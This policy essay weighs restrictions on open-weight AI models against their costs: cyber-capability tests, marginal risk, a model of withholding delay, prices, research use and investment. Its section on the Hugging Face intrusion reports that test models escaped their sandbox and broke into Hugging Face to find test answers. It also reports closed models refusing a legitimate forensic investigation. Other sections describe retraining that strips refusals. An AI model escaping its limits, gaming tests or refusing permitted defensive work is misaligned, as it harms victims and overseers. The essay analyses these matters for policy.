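This rule is much narrower than Hawley's bill. DoorDash could keep using a Chinese model to answer customers' questions, but a company that writes software for the Navy could not use one for that work. In practice the rule might also affect products sold to other customers, because a contractor with a few government customers may find it easier to remove a model from all its products than to maintain two versions.

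The effect of a ban would also depend on whether it covered hosting. Masnick notes that people can run the smaller open-weight models on their own computers, but the larger ones need a cloud setup. If the government banned American cloud companies from hosting unapproved models, most small businesses would lose practical access to K3 even though downloading it remained legal. The chairs' recommendation, as The Record describes it, concerns where the models are used and does not extend to a hosting ban.

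### Support for American open-weight models

The same House report recommends building up American open models, so that companies have something to switch to. This had been the administration's stated policy for more than a year. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, said open models had geostrategic value. It called for giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power and helping small businesses that want to adopt open models. Lambert campaigned for the same goal through the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models, which urged the United States to fund several laboratories, each with more than 10,000 leading chips.

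Companies also defended open weights during the K3 dispute. OpenAI and Google did not at first sign Nvidia's letter supporting them, but did so within days, according to Masnick. He expects an open-weight model to become basic internet infrastructure, as the operating system Linux did, and argues that restrictions would guarantee that people build on foreign models instead. This argument is strongest against a ban on American publication of open weights, which would leave Chinese companies with little competition. It is weaker against the chairs' plan, because American contractors who had to give up Kimi would become customers for an American alternative. But Congress cannot make a developer in Jakarta give up Kimi, so an American model would have to compete there on price and quality.

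Congress has done less for open models than these appeals ask. The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would support maintainers of critical open-source software and order studies of model-weight security, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Supporting maintainers would help secure the programs that AI systems run on, but it would not pay for the chips, data and staff needed to train an American competitor to K3.

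## Does publishing model weights add danger?

Most proposals to restrict open-weight models on safety grounds come from the worry that somebody will download a capable model, remove its safeguards and use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Once the weights have been downloaded, nobody can withdraw them. This is a reason to restrict publication only if the model would help an attacker substantially and the attacker could not get equally good help elsewhere. Hardly anyone disputes that publishers lose control of the weights, and in 2026 testers found much stronger evidence that open-weight models can carry out cyberattacks. It is harder to say how much help attackers could get elsewhere, and what defenders lose when a developer keeps a model private.

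### A decision that works in one direction

A developer can publish a model's weights at any time but can never make them private again once they are published, so wrongly withholding them and wrongly publishing them do unequal harm. Withholding a safe model delays its use by hospitals and researchers, while a dangerous model that has been published stays in circulation even after everybody agrees that publishing it was a mistake.

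How long a published model stays dangerous depends on the kind of harm it enables. A model that finds flaws in today's web browsers becomes less useful to criminals as defenders use newer models to repair those flaws. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would probably stay dangerous for much longer, because protecting a population from a new virus takes longer than updating a browser.

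Developers can at least postpone publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote their framework, did this with its model GLM-5.3. The company first let vetted security partners examine the model under controlled conditions, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

### Can safeguards survive publication?

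Refusal training usually doesn't stop a model from answering unsafe requests once its weights are public. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that extra training cut the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. CAISI, the US government's testing office, found signs that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 resists manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI adds that people who run the model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

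Most users lack the skill to retrain a large model, but Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for everyone else.

Refusal training is fragile because it teaches a model to withhold knowledge that is still in its weights. Researchers are therefore trying to keep the knowledge out by filtering dangerous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtered models resisted harmful retraining far better than models that developers had patched afterwards, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The filtered models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, for example from a web search. Removing only some of the dangerous material may also achieve much less than removing all of it. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and the model still did as well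 on biology as its general ability would predict.

A more ambitious method stores the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called GRAM. Training normally adjusts weights throughout the network, but GRAM directs the adjustments from texts on a sensitive subject into a small separate module. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model of 800 million parameters on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Deleting a module left a model much like one that had never been trained on the subject. AE Studio, which did the work with Anthropic, says the knowledge stayed out when it simulated attackers trying to retrain the model on the deleted subject. The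 same attack restored almost all the knowledge that a leading "unlearning" method had suppressed in a finished model.

If this works at full scale, a developer could publish the model without its virology module and offer the complete version to vetted laboratories through a closed service. The researchers call the work preliminary, and the largest model they tested had 5 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a related method that moves hazardous knowledge in already trained models into removable parts, so companies would not have to start again. With either method, the developer must decide where a dangerous subject ends, which is especially difficult in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge.

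Claims that a safeguard will last are also hard to compare, because research teams test against different attacks and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. A law that made publication depend on durable safeguards would need a similar common test.

### How capable are open-weight models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, but this finding covers only hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the release dates of models that performed similarly. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a gap of four months.

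The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

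The research institute Epoch AI estimated a somewhat longer gap, of six months to a year. Bengio and colleagues repeated that figure, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Epoch AI's estimate dates from 2025, so the difference may partly reflect how quickly open-weight models have improved since.

The frontier models of a few years ago could barely hack anything, so a short gap does not by itself make a model dangerous. Tests of Kimi K3 give a better idea of what downloadable models can now do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average and completed it in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, those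 models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

A criminal can try many targets, so one success in ten may be enough. If a criminal had already got into the networks of 20 companies, each as weak as the simulated one, K3 would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of completing the attack on at least one. Cost would hardly prevent this, since AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46. But real companies may have security staff who notice the intrusion and software that blocks it. The simulated network had neither, so K3 is mainly a danger to small and poorly defended organisations.

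More capable open-weight models are likely to follow. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, they would match these two between August and November. But AISI warned against treating its result as a forecast, because nobody knew whether open-weight developers could reproduce those jumps.

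There is less public evidence on biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If open-weight developers are less than a year behind in biology too, some of their models should have reached a similar level by now. AISI found that leading models outperform experts with doctorates at solving laboratory problems. But the models were answering questions, and someone who wants to make a pathogen must also obtain materials and do the laboratory work.

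### Danger compared with what?

Marginal risk is the danger that a release adds beyond what people could already do with the internet, closed models or the open-weight models already in circulation. For example, a model that explains how to grow a common bacterium adds little of this risk, because a textbook explains it too. This idea shaped a July 2024 report that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, wrote for President Biden. The agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but did not rule out restrictions on later models. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act on it.

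OpenAI's work on gpt-oss is the most detailed public attempt to measure marginal risk before a release. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least $1 million for computing, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to solve biology problems using a web browser and to break into computer systems, then compared its performance with that of other companies' open-weight models and OpenAI's closed model o3.

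The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three biology tests in OpenAI's own set. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. In four further tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability of models people could already download, and released it.

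OpenAI's choice of comparison affected this conclusion in both directions. OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. But it also compared gpt-oss with a special version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. If tricking the public version was harder than OpenAI assumed, publishing gpt-oss gave attackers more than the comparison implies. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the method but did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

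K3 is more concerning by the same reasoning. The most capable open-weight model before it, GLM-5.2, reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, and K3 reached step 17. The American models got much further, but the testers had switched off their safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't do. For a criminal who can't get around a closed model's safeguards, K3 was a substantial improvement over what was already available.

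Marginal risk can also mislead when many developers rely on it one after another. Suppose each new open-weight model raises an attacker's chance of success by 4% relative to the previous model. After twelve releases, the chance is about 1.6 times what it was at the start (1.04^12), although each developer could truthfully say that its own model added very little. Tse and colleagues, following the international report, therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

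### Whom does withholding delay?

If attackers will eventually get similar help, keeping a model private only delays them, and it may delay some people more than others. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights or distil the model, while a town's water company would go without it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

The model has three groups. Sophisticated attackers actively look for a substitute if the developer withholds its model. Defenders look for one too. Opportunistic attackers lack the means to look and depend on what anyone can download. Each group that is looking has a constant rate λ of finding an adequate substitute, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Publication gives everybody the model at once, so the capability it adds for a group, compared with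 withholding, is:

added capability = q × e^(−λt)

Here q is how useful the model is to that group. If q is 1 for every group, Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders give the following position after one year.

| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Chance of having one after a year | Capability that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
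| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic attackers | Practically unlimited | About 0% | About 1 |

Withholding has given the sophisticated attackers a lead over the defenders, as it will whenever they find substitutes faster. That doesn't yet make publication the better choice, because the opportunistic attackers gain most from it. Withholding helps, over a chosen period, if:

(harm per unit × capability added for sophisticated attackers) + (harm per unit × capability added for opportunistic attackers) + cost of irreversibility > (protection per unit × capability added for defenders)

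Suppose a unit of capability causes 8 units of harm in the hands of sophisticated attackers and 2 in the hands of opportunistic ones, and prevents 10 in the hands of defenders. Irreversibility counts as 1 more unit of harm. The left side is then 8 × 0.39 + 2 × 1 + 1, or about 6.1, and the right side is 10 × 0.50, or 5, so the developer should withhold the weights. If the sophisticated attackers would instead find a substitute in four months on average, publication would add only 0.05 for them. The left side would fall to 3.4, and the developer should publish. With these numbers, publishing becomes the better choice when that average falls below about eight and a half months.

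This calculation leaves out ordinary benefits of open weights, such as privacy. Commey's full version includes them and compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publication with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, early access for selected defenders followed by publication in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3%, and publication with almost no safeguards in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions tested. The share for permanent control rose to 32.3% with a wider range and fell to 7.7% with a narrower one.

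Early access works only if defenders use it in time. If deployment also happens at a constant rate μ, the chance that a defender has protection in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before publication at time τ is:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders get six months of early access, about as long as the gap that AISI measured, and the attacker's rate stays at 0.95, a defender that needs five months on average to deploy a fix has about a 60% chance of finishing in time. One that needs two years, as a hospital with old equipment might, has an 18% chance. Moonshot published K3's weights eleven days after opening its hosted service. Even if it had reserved those days for defenders, the faster defender would have had only about a 7% chance.

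For a policy on open weights, the weakest assumption in Commey's model is that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. When a Chinese company publishes a comparable AI model, both groups get it on the same day. An American developer that had withheld its weights would then have delayed both groups by the same few months, and most of the attackers' lead in the table would disappear. Commey acknowledges excluding events that affect both groups at once. Commey also treats a substitute as something a group either has or lacks, but Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running K3, so many people who can download it can't run it on their own machines.

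Nobody has measured the rates. Commey lists what a developer would need to find out, including how long sophisticated attackers take to get a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Until someone measures the rates, the model is more useful for showing what an argument about delay depends on than for deciding whether a particular company should publish.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

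In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most of the world's open-weight models. The intrusion lasted about four days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole passwords and other credentials, and moved through several internal systems.

The security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The team first tried leading closed models, but the requests contained real attack commands and harmful code. The models' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company.

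Supporters of open weights immediately cited the case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks argued there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do.

Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model with some of their safeguards turned off. The models escaped from the test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented the attack, because no open-weight model was behind it. But the attack shows what a very capable model can do with weakened safeguards,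 and if such a model had open weights, anyone with enough hardware could run it that way.

The defenders did benefit, but it is less clear that they needed a published model, because a closed provider could approve investigators in advance and relax the safeguards for them. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the attack. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident, argues on the website of SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, that an exception process is no substitute for a model that the team has already tested. An outside service would also receive the stolen credentials. Commey suggests that developers could give vetted organisations an unpublished model to run on their own machines. That might have worked well for Hugging Face, but a small company under attack for the first time would probably not have been vetted.

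Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That experience also doesn't show how often those safeguards obstruct defenders, because nobody gave the same log to several models under the same conditions.

### Why biology may favour attackers

Dario Amodei rejects the idea that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as an example in the July statement on Anthropic's website denying any wish for a ban. He argued that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, and that defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

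This seriously limits what the Hugging Face case can prove. The company closed the holes the attacker had used and rebuilt the affected machines within days. A country hit by a new virus would have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. An open-weight model in every hospital would speed up only part of that work. But Amodei's example is still a prediction. Tests of gpt-oss found that it was clearly weak at correcting laboratory instructions, one of the things a novice would need most help with, but that model is now well over a year old.

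Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether a model does what its developers intend). Testing each model would then establish whether publishing its weights adds danger. He acknowledges that testing would need to be global and include China, and thinks this is possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks. He does not think stopping American companies from using Chinese models is the answer, since people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

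Testing of this kind would base a decision about K3 on what it can do, which is better than judging it by its country of origin or licence, but the tests are not fully dependable. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". For an open-weight model, testers would also have to do what OpenAI did and retrain the model to do harm.

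A model that failed could not be published. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but that does not settle what should happen to models that have them.

### Waiting for the first serious harm

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports in *Open Questions On Open Weights* that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. He thinks open-weight AI will probably be unsustainable in the long run, but he would not campaign for a ban now.

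Alexander argues that governments resist paying to prevent a disaster but react strongly once one has begun, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He concludes that people who worry about AI should use their influence to push for preventive measures only where waiting for the first harm would be too late. He thinks this is true of a superintelligent AI that tries to seize power, because it would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He doesn't think it is true of criminals with open-weight models, because if they caused billions of dollars in damage by hacking, governments would ban the models long before the internet collapsed.

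Alexander extends this argument to biological attacks. Most people who attempt them fail, and the median attack on Wikipedia's list of those by non-state groups killed no one. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The early result might be an anthrax letter that kills two people instead of one, and he expects that to be enough to bring on a ban.

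The weakest premise is that the small attack will come before the large one. Alexander says the strongest counterargument is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the time AI can make them slightly worse and the time it can make them far worse. Suppose such attacks occur once every two years on average, and AI takes one year to go from doubling their effect to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attack that year, and so no warning, is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Alexander replies that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. At three attacks a year, the chance of no warning would fall to e^(−3), or about 5%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Alexander adds that hacking alone might alarm governments enough to act.

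A warning would also have to come before anyone published the truly dangerous model. If a more capable model appeared while the police were still working out whether the anthrax letter's sender had used AI, a ban a month later could stop further releases but could not recall that model.

For hacking, the case for waiting is much stronger. Criminals attack computers every day, so the first serious misuse of an open-weight model would probably show up soon, and companies can restore systems and compensate customers. But Alexander's advice is for campaigners who must choose where to use their limited influence. A legislature that already has the votes for a testing law does not need to save its influence. It would instead have to decide whether preventing the potential harm is worth the cost of the tests.

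## What a ban on open-weight models would cost

A ban would stop people from doing things they already do with open-weight models. Supporters say these models lower prices, increase competition, allow independent research, protect privacy, and free users from a supplier who can change or withdraw the model. Özcan and colleagues observe that few studies have measured the economic effects directly, so supporters often point to the value of open-source software instead. More direct evidence has appeared since, though some of it comes from people with a stake in the result.

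The harm from a ban depends first on which models it covers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models from the Hugging Face website. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, many of which fit on a good laptop, accounted for about three quarters of those downloads. A ban that applied only near the frontier would not affect those models. A ban on Chinese models would be much more disruptive, because they had reached 1.15 billion downloads by March 2026, compared with 723 million for American models. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because automated programs fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company that serves millions of customers may download a model once.

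### Prices and competition

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares what several models cost in July 2026. The last column gives the cost of running one standard set of tests, which is a better guide than the price per token because some models use many more tokens than others.

| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the test set |
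|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's tokens cost 70% less than Fable's, but running the tests on K3 cost only 57% less. K3 was also the slowest of the five models. The cheapest model in the table is closed, so a low price does not require open weights.

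Open weights may still push down everyone's prices. The browser maker Mozilla found that the price of output as good as that of GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, fell from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, and gave open models much of the credit, according to Business Standard (2026). Cheaper hardware also contributed. If hardware prices fall 30% a year, as Stanford's AI Index reports, three years would cut the price of output to about a third. Better methods and competition, including competition between closed developers, would have to explain the remaining seventeenfold drop, and nobody has separated their effects. Prices for the most advanced models have not fallen. Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024 and $50 for Fable in 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) describes a similar split, with open models giving the best value at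 low and middle prices and closed models making the fewest errors.

The best-known estimate of the money at stake is $24.8 billion a year, from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). It is based on data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers send requests to many models. In 2025 closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, although they cost about six times as much as open ones on average. Nagle and Yue calculated what customers would save by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and scored better on tests than the closed one they used, then scaled the result up to the whole market.

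That figure measures savings that customers did not take, perhaps because they valued reliability or did not want the trouble of switching. A ban would cost them only the savings they did take. Nagle and Yue also estimated the added cost if everyone using an open model moved to a closed one, and got between $350 million and $1.23 billion a year. This estimate is more relevant to a ban, but it is probably too low because it describes 2025 and leaves out any price rise by closed developers who no longer faced open competition.

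Use of open models has grown greatly since then. According to Taboga, closed models from the four leading American developers handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 but only 23% in July. Over the same six months, traffic to all other models, many of them open, grew about fifteenfold. The rest of the market has probably shifted less, since OpenRouter handled just under 1% of it in 2025 and makes switching unusually easy. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that in a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their software, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. But only 51% of those using open models had them running in finished products, compared with 63% for closed models. The developers complained mostly about deploying and maintaining the models, and seldom about their performance.

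Any company with enough chips can sell access to an open-weight model, which creates a kind of competition that a cheap closed model does not. Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. Once the weights were public, would-be subscribers could go to another host instead of waiting for Moonshot to find more chips.

It is less clear how much this threatens the leading American companies. Taboga points out that customers buy a whole service, including the software around the model, fast servers and someone to hold responsible when it fails. Publishing weights gives competitors none of that. Around K3's release, shares in Z.ai fell 35% and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost 6.5%. Other news also moved markets that week, but the pattern suggests investors expected K3 to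 take business mainly from companies selling similar models. Even so, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies a ban might shield, wrote on its website that stopping American businesses from using these models "would protect US AI companies from competition".

### Research

Scientists now use open-weight models routinely. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for language models used in the research itself, excluding help with writing. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single family of models, 44% used an open-weight one. Among those that used several families, often to compare them, 87% included at least one open-weight family.

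These figures measure how common open models are, not how hard they would be to replace. A sociologist who uses Alibaba's Qwen to sort newspaper articles by topic could probably use a closed model instead. A researcher who wants to trace how a model produces an answer, or retrain it and see what changes, needs the weights. So does anyone who wants to repeat an experiment on exactly the same model in five years, since a commercial provider may have retired it by then. Even with the weights, outsiders can't check everything, because most publishers keep the training data private.

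Dunivin found that Chinese models accounted for about 60% of the open-weight use in single-family papers. After adjusting for other differences, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions and 9% of those with no visible link to China. Other open-weight models appeared in a further 18.5% of the latter group. A ban on Chinese models in the West would therefore disrupt perhaps one in eleven papers with no visible Chinese link, and a ban on all open weights would disrupt more than one in four. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing the Chinese models alone would be a "big problem for doing research". A legislature could exempt universities from a ban on use, but an exemption from a ban on publication would help less, because there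 would be no new weights to download unless developers shared them privately.

### Privacy and a model nobody can withdraw

People can run open-weight models on their own machines, which keeps their data there. Nobody has a good count of how many people do this, because marketplaces such as OpenRouter record only requests sent to hosting companies.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) describes open-weight models as often "inert for most users", who lack the hardware to run them and have to use a commercial service. These customers must still trust a host with their data, but they can choose which one. A German clinic, for example, could use a German host whatever country the model came from. Local models also suit machines that cannot wait for a distant data centre to respond or rely on staying connected to it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American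 AI leadership* (2026) gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone.

The benefit of not depending on a supplier was fairly abstract until June 2026, when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because of a government order. A contract could require a company to keep an old model available for some years, but it could not have overridden that order. Foreign customers noticed the shutdown, and according to Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*, Reuters published a diplomatic cable in which Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to play down fears of AI "kill switches", because countries were abandoning American models. Scott Alexander, in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, considers open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property.

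The owner of a downloaded model still depends on someone else for the next one. If Moonshot stopped publishing, a company with products built on K3 could keep using it, but K3 would fall further behind newer models every month. The company would also have nobody to sue if the model failed. Taboga thinks this is why many banks and hospitals stay with suppliers of closed models.

### The letter of 24 July

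Most of these benefits appear in the open letter that technology companies published during the dispute over K3. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the first version, has 25 signers and cites no data for its claims. The signers argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, create competition in models, chips and cloud services, and free customers from dependence on one provider. They also argue that openness makes AI safer because more people can find and fix flaws, but they admit that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, pay for shared training data and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defend distillation as a normal technique and want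 the law to deal with unlawful copying separately.

According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft organised the letter and 235 companies had signed it by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270 names, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

Many of the signers would make money if open models spread. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out data centres, and smaller signers such as Together AI sell access to models that other companies paid to train. DoorDash, which the House committee chairs named as a user of Chinese models, signed too. OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, but signing did not commit either company to publishing anything.

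Developers of closed models have the opposite interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that successful open models could turn AI into a commodity and reduce the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both preparing to go public. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios had reported that both companies were warning Washington about powerful open-weight models. Amodei agrees with the signers about access and customers' control, and about competition "at least for some use cases". He mainly disagrees with them about whether openness makes AI safer.

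Some of the research also has ties to the dispute. Nagle also works for the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter. Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, signed it too, as did Mozilla, which ran the developer survey with SlashData. Yet this group's most striking result, that customers passed up cheaper open models that scored better, does little to support the case for open weights. Taboga, who works at Italy's central bank, and Dunivin, at the University of Stuttgart, have no such connection.

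### Would open weights starve frontier research?

On 17 July, the day after K3 appeared, Dean Ball made an economic argument against open-weight models. In a post on X, which onusoz (2026) reproduces in full, he called them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage companies from investing in AI. He had joined OpenAI by then, so his employer's profits were at stake, although he had described the economics behind the argument in June. In an essay quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that developers earn back the cost of a model in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up and profits shrink.

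Suppose a company spends $2 billion training a model, then earns $500 million a month from it for six months, for a net gain of $1 billion. If an open model of similar quality appears after three months and cuts monthly earnings to $100 million, the company earns $1.8 billion and loses $200 million. Investors who expect this will not fund the next model.

Ball then argues that if private companies can't recover the cost of training, the state will have to provide AI as "digital public infrastructure", an outcome he calls "full AI communism". As evidence he recalls that supporters of open models lobbied him when he worked in government for a federal data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models and give them away. But he does not want a ban, and calls talk of banning open models "one of the dumber motifs of AI policy discussion".

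In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply published six days later, Kristian Stout (2026) argues that Ball confuses a commodity with communism. Competing products often become nearly interchangeable in ordinary markets, and their prices then fall. A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be kept from using. It doesn't have to come from the government. Open-source software fits the definition, and private companies and volunteers supply it. Linux, a free operating system, copied much of what Windows did, yet companies built Android and most of the cloud-computing business on it. They profited from other things, such as applications and data.

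Stout also argues, against Ball, that free models are little threat if customers will keep paying for the best ones, and that if they won't, the best models were not worth the extra price. This overlooks the possibility that customers value an invention highly but still buy a cheap copy as soon as there is one, so that nobody can afford to make the next invention. Patents exist to prevent this. How serious the problem is for AI depends on how much open developers copy. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that if the accusations of distillation are true, the closed companies have largely paid for the progress of open models.

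Ball answered the comparison with Linux by arguing that frontier AI needs enormous amounts of capital. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, replied that the internet did too. The internet's basic protocols were free, but companies spent heavily on cables and data centres and earned the money back from services.

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and the evidence so far favours Stout. Investors briefly acted on a version of Ball's theory in January 2025. DeepSeek R1 cost less than a twentieth as much per token as the OpenAI model it rivalled, and Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in days because investors expected companies to need fewer chips. But Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Use of the leading American developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew almost fortyfold in the 18 months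 after R1. Mozilla estimated in July 2026 that open models handled about a third of AI use but earned 4% of the revenue.

Ball's first claim could still be true, because investment might have grown even faster without open competition. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that long-term American interest rates tended to fall slightly around the release of closed models and rise slightly around the release of open ones. Investors may therefore expect the two kinds of model to affect the economy differently, but the results have several possible explanations.

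The claim about state provision has less support. The letter's signers asked for public money, and Chinese local governments give companies vouchers for computing power, so Ball is right that subsidies and open models often go together. But a subsidised industry with private owners is very different from a state monopoly. Moonshot was reportedly planning to sell shares at a valuation of about $30 billion, and Google and Nvidia publish open models for commercial reasons.

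Whether slower investment would be bad depends on one's values. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Nathan Lambert agrees with Ball that open weights reduce the leading companies' profits and will delay the most powerful AI. He welcomes this because it gives society more time to solve hard problems and leaves less power with a few companies, while cheaper models spread through the rest of the economy. Someone who fears that China will reach very powerful AI first could agree that open weights have these effects but consider them harmful.

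### Would users turn to something worse?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may move the danger elsewhere. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, expects that people would use AI through unofficial channels, countries would depend more on foreign cloud companies, and customers would move to providers outside Western rules.

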